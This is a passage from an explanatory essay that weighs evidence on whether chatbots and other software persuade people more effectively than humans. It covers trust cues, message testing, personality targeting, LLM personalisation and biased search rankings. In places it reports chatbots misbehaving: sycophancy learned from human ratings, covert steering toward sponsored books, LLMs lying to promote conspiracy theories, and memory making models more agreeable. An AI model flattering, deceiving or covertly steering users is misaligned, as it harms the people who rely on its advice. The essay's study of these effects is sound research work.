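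In Walsh's (2025) article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala says people are more open to arguments from AI because they tend to assume that a human opponent is uninformed, biased and out to win, whereas they think of AI as well informed and with no wish to persuade anyone. Being open to an argument doesn't mean accepting it, though. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) did find that people's views moved further towards those of an opponent they believed was an AI. But the researchers asked about the opponent's identity only after the debate, so being persuaded may have led people to conclude that they had faced a machine.

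These results conflict on whether people respond better to humans or machines, but in both cases people responded better to the source they thought was less biased. In the Stanford experiments, that was the AI, and people were more receptive to it. In the vaccine study, people thought the supposed human was more neutral, and he changed more minds. Participants' ratings of neutrality statistically accounted for much of his advantage, although ratings given after a conversation may partly reflect how it went.

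### A visible motive matters more than a face

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, varied how biased ChatGPT appeared without changing the software itself. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits make a country poorer. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

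Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. A milder warning about the opposing party reduced the effect by 23%. A notice that mentioned bias without stating its direction reduced the effect significantly less than either warning. Participants who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

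This is the best evidence that a visible motive can set off people's defences without anyone being present, though a warning about the opposing party may stir up party loyalty as well as doubts about the source. Most of the persuasion also survived the warning. The chatbot was defending the view of most economists, so knowing its leanings made people harder to persuade without making them more discerning, and left them closer to their original mistakes.

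People react to human speakers in much the same way. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which jurors discounted an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had received a fee. In the experiment on sexual harassment statements described earlier, people also became more doubtful when they learned of a possible motive to lie. But seeing and hearing the speaker makes people more trusting and hardly more accurate. The second premise is therefore wrong if it means that the defences require meeting face to face, but more plausible if it means that they work best when people can tell what the speaker wants. This would also explain how people learned to discount posters and commercials, and why so few readers noticed anything wrong when a chatbot steered them towards sponsored books.

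Accountability has less direct support, because none of these experiments varied what the speaker stood to lose by being wrong. The case for it rests mainly on the fact that people in ordinary life catch lies late and with other people's help. Bond and DePaulo argue that victims then shun the liar and warn others, so skilled liars have trouble keeping their relationships. For that to work, the victim has to discover the lie, remember who told it and compare her experience with other people's. The company behind a chatbot has a reputation to lose, but each user sees only her own conversation and may never learn that it told her neighbour something different.

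## What can software do that a human persuader cannot?

A villager could lose his neighbours' help if he lied, which gave them a reason to believe him. Biologists and economists call this costly signalling, where a signal is worth believing because faking it would do the sender more harm than good. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, explains that the harm can come either from producing the signal or later, if the signal proves misleading. A peacock's large tail uses energy and attracts predators, so only a healthy bird can sustain one. Some sparrows have a badge of feathers that marks them as good fighters, and other birds attack or exclude them if the badge is misleading. Human speech relies heavily on this later kind of harm. A person who says "certainly" is more persuasive than one who says "maybe", but her reputation suffers more if she is wrong.

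A chatbot can sound like a knowledgeable and caring adviser without the effort it takes a person to learn a subject or care about someone. This is the main argument for the third premise, that people misread the cues software sends. Software also helps the persuader more directly, because a company can try out many messages on its users and keep whichever works best.

### Effort as evidence

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) argues that people often treat mental effort as evidence of what someone knows or wants. A good apology, for example, describes what happened and why it hurt. Writing one takes understanding and time, so it suggests that the offender grasps the harm and values the relationship. In experiments the paper cites, people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when AI had done much of the writing. Using AI only to correct spelling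 or grammar had neither effect.

AI can destroy a signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tailored application letter is worth 40 minutes of an applicant's time. A good programmer, who quickly sees what the job needs, can write one in 20 minutes, while a weak programmer would take an hour. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can take a tailored letter as a sign of ability. If an LLM cuts both times to a minute, everybody sends a tailored letter and the employer learns nothing from it. If the LLM only halved both times, the weak programmer would send a tailored letter too, but the good one could still stand out with a letter 50% longer. That would take the good programmer 15 minutes and the weak one 45, which is more than the letter is worth.

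### Maynard's "honest non-signals"

Maynard applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Their fluency, warmth, helpfulness and apparent disinterest are "honest" because chatbots really do write well and help, but they are "non-signals" because a user can't infer from them what she would infer from the same traits in a person. A salesman who spends an hour with one customer gives up time with others, so his patience suggests that he cares about her or badly wants the sale. A chatbot can be equally patient with everyone while giving up almost nothing.

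The argument holds even if chatbots are usually right. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, users have good reason to trust its answers. But the wrong answer is as well written as the other nine, so the quality of the writing doesn't help users find the mistake.

Disinterest differs from the other characteristics because the company behind a chatbot may well have a stake in its advice. Maynard's hypothesis excludes deliberate manipulation and covers only systems designed to be useful. It therefore doesn't cover the chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored books while appearing disinterested.

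### Four ways vigilance might fail

The hypothesis involves four mechanisms, which could all operate in the same conversation. The first is fluency. People tend to take fluent writing as a sign of truth, but an LLM writes just as fluently when the content is wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives this mechanism some support. In its experiments, people who read an LLM's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were paying attention to how sure the explanation sounded, so the standard wording misled their judgement rather than bypassing it, and better wording can partly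 correct the error.

The second mechanism combines warmth with competence. In a person, these traits suggest that she is willing and able to help, and a human expert has usually earned that reputation in situations where she could have failed. She also shows competence by admitting its limits, as when a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist. Maynard argues that LLMs don't naturally mark their limits this way. A user may know that she is talking to software and still respond to its manner as she would to a person's.

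*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found that people can rate a chatbot as more helpful when it misleads them. In its experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the LLM as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against, and reported greater trust in AI.

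Maynard's third mechanism is delegation. People have long used notebooks and calculators to save mental effort, but a chatbot can also make judgements for them. The shopper might ask it whether a review site is reliable, or whether an argument for the more expensive model makes sense. She then has no separate check on the chatbot. Maynard cites a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, but acknowledges that people who think less critically may use AI more.

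The last mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly, so the models learn to agree. Maynard suggests that users may miss sycophancy because there is no strategy behind it to notice. This is the least convincing of the four mechanisms, because a listener who knows that her work was poor can recognise flattery from the praise itself, without detecting a strategy. Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it, however. *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier work in which people responded to a computer's flattery even when they knew where it came from.

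### Why not discount chatbots like advertisements?

Like chatbot answers, advertising claims take little effort to produce, and people have learned to discount them. Maynard thinks chatbots are different because their answers look as if they took effort. Anyone can print "the best vacuum cleaner in the world", but a page that compares motors and filters for a third-floor flat with a dog looks like an hour's work by someone who knows the trade. An advertiser also plainly wants to sell something and tells everybody the same thing, whereas a chatbot has no obvious stake and answers the shopper's own question, which would require attention from a person.

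All this depends on people failing to notice how easy such writing has become to produce, and evidence from the job market suggests that they can notice quickly. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, gave some of its members a tool that wrote a tailored application with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines more than five million applications from the months before and after. Employers could not see who had used the tool, but the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool, so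 the tool may not explain the whole change.

This scepticism can protect employers from polished letters, but it doesn't help them identify good workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same website. Before LLMs, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved the writer's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because the workers who wrote them were more likely to complete the job. After LLMs spread, tailored letters no longer predicted this. In a simulated market where letters carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

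These employers had several advantages over someone asking a chatbot for advice. A typical job attracted about 50 applications, so they saw many suspiciously well-tailored letters side by side. They could find out later whether the person they hired had done the work. They also knew that every applicant wanted the job, whereas a chatbot's user may see no motive behind its advice. People can therefore learn to discount text that has become easy to write, as employers on Freelancer.com did, but chatbot users may not learn as fast.

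Maynard's own list of exceptions fits this well. He expects the mechanisms to weaken when:

- someone has warned users that the system may be unreliable or trying to mislead them
- users know they are making an important decision and think it through deliberately
- they repeatedly see the system make mistakes and get clear feedback about them
- they know the subject well enough to spot errors
- they are comparing its answers with other sources

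The hypothesis should therefore apply best when people ask casual questions about unfamiliar subjects and the chatbot is their only source. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable than others, which seems to conflict with the exception for experts.

Maynard calls the evidence "suggestive rather than definitive" and says that no one has yet tested the hypothesis directly. One test would compare an LLM's text with equally fluent text by a person, to see whether readers believe the LLM's text more. Another would add hedges and hesitations to an LLM's answers and measure whether people believe them less. For now, the evidence on fluency and the evidence on sycophancy are separate, and neither shows that vigilance fails in the way Maynard proposes.

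### Fogg's list of advantages

Researchers were asking what computers add to persuasion long before chatbots could hold a conversation. B.J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist, began calling the subject "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", in 1993. One of the first examples, according to the introduction to his book *Persuasive Technology* (reproduced on GlobalSpec), was a program from the late 1970s that taught teenagers about smoking, drugs and exercise. The book lists six advantages that computers have over human persuaders.

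| Advantage | What software can do | What a salesman can do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Send a reminder every day for years | Call again until someone tells him to stop |
| Anonymity | Take an embarrassing question from someone who gives no name | See who is asking |
| Data | Search the purchases of millions of customers | Remember his regulars |
| Many forms | Combine text, sound, video and simulations | Talk, gesture and demonstrate the product |
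| Scale | Talk to a million people at once | Talk to one household at a time |
| Ubiquity | Reach people in bed or on the bus | Reach them in the shop or on the doorstep |

Some of these abilities help the user as much as the persuader. MIT Technology Review (2010) quotes a claim that GlowCaps, pill-bottle caps that remind patients to take their medicine, raised the share of patients who took it from 50% to between 80% and 90%. Anonymity can help people who are too embarrassed to ask a doctor, though it may also lead them to disclose more than they would to a salesman.

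Persistence can also annoy people. *The Ethics Of Persuasion* (Cerejo, 2018), an article for designers, describes how Cerejo's son gave up his phone for Lent and came back to hundreds of notifications from a single game. Cerejo compares this to a used-car salesman who follows a customer around after one visit. Such a salesman would provoke reactance, and a phone owner who feels pestered can turn the notifications off.

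The biggest change was the combination of scale and data. A television commercial reached millions of people with one message, and a salesman could adapt his message but reached few people. Berdichevsky and colleagues point out that software can be "simultaneously mass-manufactured and user-specific". They also note that persuasion is often a side effect of another feature, such as a search engine's changing logo, which gives people a reason to come back. Users who don't expect persuasion may be less guarded against it. Because of the scale, operators may also not see what their software is doing. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people review few of the vast number of conversations that chatbots hold.

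Fogg adds that computers control how people can interact with them. A customer can interrupt a salesman, change the subject or ask to see something he hadn't planned to show her, but a program with menus and buttons offers only the choices its designers included. Cerejo describes a social network that blocked its mobile website and asked him to install its app, with no way to dismiss the request.

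Chatbots have weakened this advantage in one respect, because a user can type whatever she likes. She still depends on the chatbot to tell her which products exist. If it recommends two vacuum cleaners out of forty, she can ask many questions about both and never learn that a third would have suited her better. A shop also chooses which products to offer, but its customers know they are in a shop, whereas a chatbot's user may not realise that it has narrowed her choice.

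### How testing finds what works

An operator with many users can improve a message without understanding why it persuades anyone. The procedure is simple.

1. Write several versions of the message and show each one to a random group of users.
2. Count how many people in each group respond, for example by clicking, buying or signing up.
3. Send more of the new arrivals to whichever version is ahead, while still sending some to the others in case its lead was luck.
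4. Replace the losers with new versions, and repeat the whole process separately for different types of user.

The last step can find differences that don't show up in an overall average. Suppose half of a shopping site's visitors own pets. An opening question about pet hair persuades 3.0% of the pet owners and 1.4% of the others to buy a vacuum cleaner, while one about price persuades 1.8% of the pet owners and 2.6% of the others. Each question averages 2.2%, so a test on all visitors would show no difference between them. Asking pet owners about hair and everyone else about price would raise the average to 2.8%.

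This procedure does not refer to trust, fear or any other mental state. The question about hair might work because pet owners feel understood or because it reminds them of a dirty sofa, but the number of buyers would be the same either way.

Automated message testing complicates an early definition of the field. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) held that a computer is persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or adopt it intend to change someone's attitudes or behaviour. A system that tests sales messages fits that definition because its operator wants more sales. But the system might settle on a message that works by misleading people, even though nobody intended this or knows about it, so asking the designers about their intentions would not uncover the problem.

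### A worked example

A good salesman also tries different openings and remembers what worked. His trouble is that he meets too few people to tell a slightly better opening from a lucky week. Suppose one opening gets a response from 2.0% of people and another from 2.4%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to detect such a difference:

people per version ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

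Here *p* is the average of the two response rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of reporting one when the versions are equally good. With *p* at 0.022 and *d* at 0.004,

16 × 0.022 × 0.978 ÷ 0.004² ≈ 21,500

Two versions therefore need about 43,000 people. A salesman who meets 20 people every day would take almost six years to meet that many, while a service with a million daily users, arriving evenly through the day, would take about an hour.

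| What the test compares | People needed in total | Salesman, 20 people a day | Service, a million users a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% against 2.4% | 43,000 | 6 years | 1 hour |
| 2.0% against 2.2% | 164,000 | 23 years | 4 hours |
| 2.0% against 2.4%, separately for ten types of user | 430,000 | 59 years | 10 hours |

Halving the difference in response rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so the salesman cannot identify small improvements. He would also gain little from them, since an extra 0.4 percentage points would bring him one more response every twelve or thirteen days, compared with 4,000 more every day for the service.

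The comparison is a little unfair to the salesman, who can ask a customer why she said no and learn from his colleagues. Such testing also predates computers. Mail-order companies compared advertisements by counting the coupons readers sent back, though they had to wait for the post. Software made each round of testing much faster and cheaper, and LLMs can now also write the new versions.

The method can be wrong even with large numbers. If each test has a 5% risk of error, a company that runs a hundred tests between equally good messages will declare about five false winners. A real winner may also stop working once people get used to it. And the method can only choose among the versions that a person or program has written, so if none is persuasive, it will pick the least bad one.

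### What the tests measure

A testing system improves whatever its operator measures, usually something quick and easy to record, such as clicks, purchases or approval ratings. Fogg recommended in 1998 that researchers judge persuasive computers by changes in behaviour rather than attitudes, partly because they can measure behaviour without relying on what people say about themselves. Companies also have a financial reason to measure behaviour, since purchases bring in revenue.

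Berdichevsky and colleagues describe Amazon's Gold Box, which offered each customer ten discounted products once a day and gave them at most an hour to accept. The site chose the products partly from the customer's past purchases, and each visit gave it more data for choosing the next ones. The Gold Box succeeded if the customer bought something and returned, whether or not they believed anything new about the products.

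A click or a purchase doesn't necessarily show that someone's beliefs have changed. Someone may click on a headline because she finds it ridiculous, or buy a saucepan because the offer is about to end. In the British petition experiments described earlier, the chatbots that changed attitudes most did not reliably gain the most signatures, so an operator who selected for signatures would have learned little about how to change minds. Users' ratings are no more reliable as a guide, since people in the conspiracy experiments rated the misleading version of the LLM more highly. A company that chose between the two versions by rating would have picked the one that spread conspiracy theories, even if it had no interest in promoting them.

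This weakens the strong version of the argument, in which an operator moves beliefs in any direction it chooses. Much company testing is not aimed at beliefs, so its success at winning clicks is poor evidence that it can change what people think. But the obstacle is mostly a lack of motive, because an operator who cared about beliefs could ask users to rate their agreement with a statement, as researchers do. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the same rule of thumb would call for about 10,000 answers per version to detect a difference of one point. With a million daily users, of whom one in a hundred answered, comparing two versions would take two days. Finding out whether the change lasted would take longer, because the operator would have to wait and ask the same people again.

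## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

The fourth premise, that software adapts to the individual, is true of many programs. But it supports the argument only if adapting makes software more persuasive. In the earlier example, a shopping site gained by asking pet owners about hair and everyone else about price, but those numbers were invented, and real audiences may not differ as clearly.

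The possible gain from tailoring depends on how differently people respond to the same messages. Suppose half of an audience is cautious and half adventurous, and a campaign has written one message for each half. If each message moves its intended half by 7 points and the other half by 2, sending everyone the same message produces an average shift of 4.5 points, while matching messages to people produces 7. If the shifts are 5 and 4 points instead, a single message still averages 4.5, but matching raises that only to 5. Mistakes about who is cautious reduce the gain. A campaign that sorted 80% of people correctly would gain 1.5 points over a single message in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

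### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested matching advertisements to personality in three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose an audience by personality, but they could choose people who had "liked" particular things. In the researchers' database of users' likes and personality test scores, for example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. For a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverted women and others for introverted women, then showed both kinds to both audiences.

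The paper's summary reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, but these figures come from different campaigns. Matching the beauty advertisements raised purchases but made no difference to clicks. The extra clicks came from a crossword app's campaign, which matched advertisements to people's openness to experience (how far they prefer novelty to convention). Even in that campaign, matching increased installations only among people low in openness. More open people installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advertisement, but that difference could easily be chance.

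The purchases look less impressive as absolute numbers:

| Beauty advertisement | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to personality | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 |

Matching raised purchases by 54%, or about one extra sale per 19,000 women. More than 99.98% of the women bought nothing, whichever advertisement they saw. The retailer could still profit from the difference, because each sale cost about £8 in advertising with a matched message and between £10 and £16 with a mismatched one.

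The 54% also comes from comparing matched advertisements with ones written for the opposite personality, which may have put people off. Suppose an ordinary advertisement would have sold to 12 women in 100,000. Matching would then have improved sales by about a quarter, and mismatching would have cut them by nearly a fifth. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that mismatching does put people off. In both of its studies, donation appeals that addressed the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one.

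In their third campaign, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored advertisement with the company's usual one, for a puzzle game whose likely players tended to be introverts. The usual message began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored one asked whether the reader had had a hard day and suggested a puzzle to wind down with. The share of people who installed the game was 0.32% with the usual message and 0.37% with the tailored one, a difference of one installation for every 2,000 people. The tailored message may simply have been better written, although Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation.

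A more serious objection is that Facebook's software, rather than the researchers, decided which members of each audience saw an advertisement. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms use an advertisement's content to decide which users see it, so researchers can't separate the effect of the advertisement from the effect of who saw it. If the software happened to show the matched beauty advertisements to women who shopped more, those advertisements would have sold more even if the wording made no difference. In the crossword campaign, one advertisement reached 8,926 people low in openness and the other reached 18,210. That imbalance doesn't prove that the groups differed in other ways, but a random split would have made them about equal in size. The campaigns are therefore suggestive evidence that matching works, but they don't give a reliable estimate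 of how much it helps.

### The Cambridge Analytica claims

Many people first heard of psychological targeting through Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and advertised its skill at profiling voters. In 2018, news that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users caused a scandal, and the firm closed that year. Michal Kosinski, one of Matz's co-authors, never worked for the firm. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business that his research had shown that such targeting was an effective tool of mass persuasion.

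The privacy scandal was real, but it didn't show that the firm's profiles had changed anyone's vote. In Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden points out that changing someone's mind about politics is much harder than selling them a new shampoo, and that nobody knew how much such targeting had affected votes. News reports suggested that a 2016 campaign had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but Matz and colleagues called this uncertain.

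Van der Linden also warns against dismissing small effects. In an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote had an effect of only about 0.39%, yet produced about 282,000 extra votes. Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election by about 77,000 votes across three states. But getting people to vote is easier than changing whom they vote for, and the messages didn't depend on personality profiles.

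There is some evidence that matching also works for political advertisements. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used a language model to predict how much real political messages from Facebook in Britain would appeal to people high or low in openness. Matched messages were still more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

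### Giving personal data to a language model

Matz's team had to write a separate advertisement for each type of person, whereas an LLM can write one for each individual. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four early studies, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT about exercise, the environment and charity influenced people more than unpersonalised ones. It calls personalisation "a decisive factor" and says an experiment in which people debated GPT-4 confirms this.

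That experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, provides weaker support than it first appeared to. Its 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned the side each participant argued. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's side.

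| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human who had no facts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who debated a human without the facts ended up above some level of agreement, these estimates imply that about 34% would do so after debating GPT-4 without the facts, and about 44% after debating GPT-4 with them.

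The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the facts. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them, and each version debated only 150 people. The version with the facts had 48.7% higher odds of persuading its opponent, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The article originally called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that statement and acknowledged that the comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped. The best estimate is still a large gain, but the experiment was too small to rule out the possibility that personalisation made no difference.

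Pooling studies doesn't yet help show whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, but only one, the study of GPT-4 debates, included personalisation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, made a more direct comparison. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on politics in schools. Some participants read one generic message. Others read a message for which GPT-4 had been given their age, religion, income, occupation, home town, party and several other facts, with instructions not to mention these openly. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which had the same personal data.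 It argued directly with one group and asked the other questions to help them persuade themselves. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. Neither the tailored message nor the direct conversation was detectably more persuasive than the generic message. The questioning approach was often the weakest.

One reason may be that GPT-4 made little use of the personal information it was given. When Argyle and colleagues had an LLM summarise the main argument of each message, the tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments. The researchers wanted this so that differences in argument wouldn't distort the comparison. But a human canvasser who knew that a voter ran a farm might choose a different argument, such as the need for seasonal workers. In the GPT-4 debates, the researchers found no difference in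 the personalised version's writing style, so they suspect that it raised different issues with different people.

### A small gain in a very large study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had enough participants, nearly 77,000, to find effects that smaller studies would miss. It tried three ways of using personal data:

- giving the chatbot the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it
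- training the chatbot on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI
- training a second model on the same kind of data to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point. Without personalisation the effect was 8.5 points, so the personal data made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalisation did. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, which is also a form of tailoring, worked worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

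These results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues say they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. The interval from the GPT-4 debates includes both small and large gains. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 54,000 people per version, by the rule of thumb used earlier for testing messages. Adjusting for people's initial ratings, as the larger study did, reduces this number, but researchers would still need far more than the 300 or so people in each of Argyle's groups.

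Weak comparisons have also made personalisation look better than it is. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes political experiments in which chatbots adapted their answers to people's stated preferences. After three experiments, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose answers were not personalised, and the advantage did not hold up.

Other studies differ in what they count as success. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to signals from the user's body, distinguishes how persuasive people find a message from how much their attitudes change. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but didn't consistently affect whether they donated. Similarly, a tailored message can seem more relevant without changing the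 reader's mind.

### Traits and replies

Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher, told Kellogg Insight that demographic facts may be too broad to help much, and that what people do and write online reveals more about them. For example, a chatbot can infer very little about which vacuum cleaner a shopper wants from the fact that she is 34 and lives in a city. If she says that her last one was too heavy to carry upstairs, the chatbot can answer that objection without data on her age or personality.

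*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found only a small gain from giving chatbots personal data, but the chatbots without it could still respond to everything people wrote. Someone who opposed a policy because of its cost would probably mention cost early on, so a chatbot given her reasons beforehand had only a brief advantage. The study therefore measured the value of having information about people in advance, not the total value of adapting to them.

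Comparing a conversation with a fixed message comes closer to measuring that total. In the same study, talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 52% more for the later model GPT-4.5. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and let the chatbot make more claims, so replying to the individual may explain only part of the difference. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, although they used an older model and limited conversations to six turns.

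On this evidence, the fourth premise is true but adds less to the argument than people feared after Cambridge Analytica. A few stored facts about a person make an LLM slightly more persuasive at best. Answering her objections as she raises them may matter more, but human persuaders can do that too, and she can see it happening.

### Chatbots that remember

The experiments so far mostly gave chatbots a few facts about each person, but a company that runs a chatbot may hold months of someone's conversations. AI companies are working hard on tools that remember their users, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2026), and say that this makes the tools more useful. Teeny notes that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that the chatbot could even prompt them to reveal things that would help an advertiser.

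In February 2026, MIT News described a study that tested how two weeks of people's everyday conversations with an LLM changed the answers of five LLMs. Four became more agreeable, and a short user profile stored in the model's memory had the largest effect. The models echoed users' political views more only when they could infer those views from the conversations.

This suggests that memory could shift a chatbot's answers towards its user's opinions, as well as help it change those opinions. An agreeable chatbot may make someone more confident of a belief she already holds but be bad at arguing her out of it. The study measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether users' beliefs changed. To test that, researchers would have to let a chatbot use some people's real histories but not others', then compare how far the two groups' opinions moved. No one appears to have published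 such an experiment.

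## Can software change beliefs without being noticed?

A shopper who discusses vacuum cleaners with a chatbot can see that it is recommending one. Influence is harder to notice when a search engine ranks the reviews she reads, a social network selects the posts she sees, or a writing assistant suggests how to finish her sentences. The fifth premise, that software can change beliefs more subtly than advertising or propaganda can, is most plausible when influence is covert in this way, meaning that the person does not notice it, its aim or its direction.

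It is hard to measure what people notice. A direct question about bias can suggest it to people who hadn't noticed any, while a vaguer question misses those who noticed something but didn't think it worth mentioning.

### Search results

Epstein and Robertson (2015) concluded in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In their largest American experiment, 2,100 people chose between two candidates in a past Australian election, researched them on a mock search engine for about five minutes, and then chose again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but one group saw pages that favoured Julia Gillard first, another saw pages that favoured Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixture. The researchers disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other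 candidate up to third place.

The full paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate, reports that 91.4% of people showed no awareness of the bias. In a small earlier experiment without the disguise, the figure was 75%. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers counted people as aware only if they said something about the rankings had bothered them and then described the bias in a comment. Someone who noticed the bias but wasn't bothered by it would have counted as unaware.

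The paper gives the effect as 37.1%, which is a relative increase. Of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups, 701 preferred the favoured candidate before searching and 961 afterwards, a gain of 18.6 percentage points. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method on three other topics, without disguising the bias, and recruited only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The table converts all four results to percentage points.

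| Topic | Chose the favoured side before searching | Chose it afterwards | Gain in percentage points | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election | 50.1% | 68.6% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| Is AI useful or dangerous? | 50.4% | 63.0% | 12.6 | 61.8% |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 47.6% | 62.2% | 14.7 | 49.7% |
| Are people born gay, or do they choose to be? | 53.6% | 63.1% | 9.5 | 71.4% |

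These are large shifts for a few minutes of reading, but the participants had little reason to resist. Most Americans know little about Australian party leaders, and none of the participants would be governed by one. In the election experiment, the relative increase was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well.

Epstein and Robertson also ran an experiment on 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election, with rankings that favoured one of the three main candidates. Just 0.5% showed awareness of the bias, but support for the favoured candidate rose by only 10.6% in relative terms. If about a third of these voters started out favouring each candidate, that is three or four percentage points. The paper also gives a figure of 19.8%, but that figure leaves out 56 people who responded by moving away from the favoured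 candidate, which is bound to make the manipulation look stronger.

The difference matters for the claim that rankings could decide elections. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and 80% of them use a search engine that favours one candidate, so the bias reaches 8% of all voters. If it raises the candidate's share of their votes by 18.6 percentage points, as in the Australian experiment, the candidate takes about 1.5% of the total vote from a single rival, and the gap between the two changes by 3 points. With a gain of 3.5 points, the gap changes by about 0.6 points. Either change could decide a close election, but both figures assume that the undecided voters all look up the candidates and that nothing they hear later changes their minds.

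### What a ranking changes

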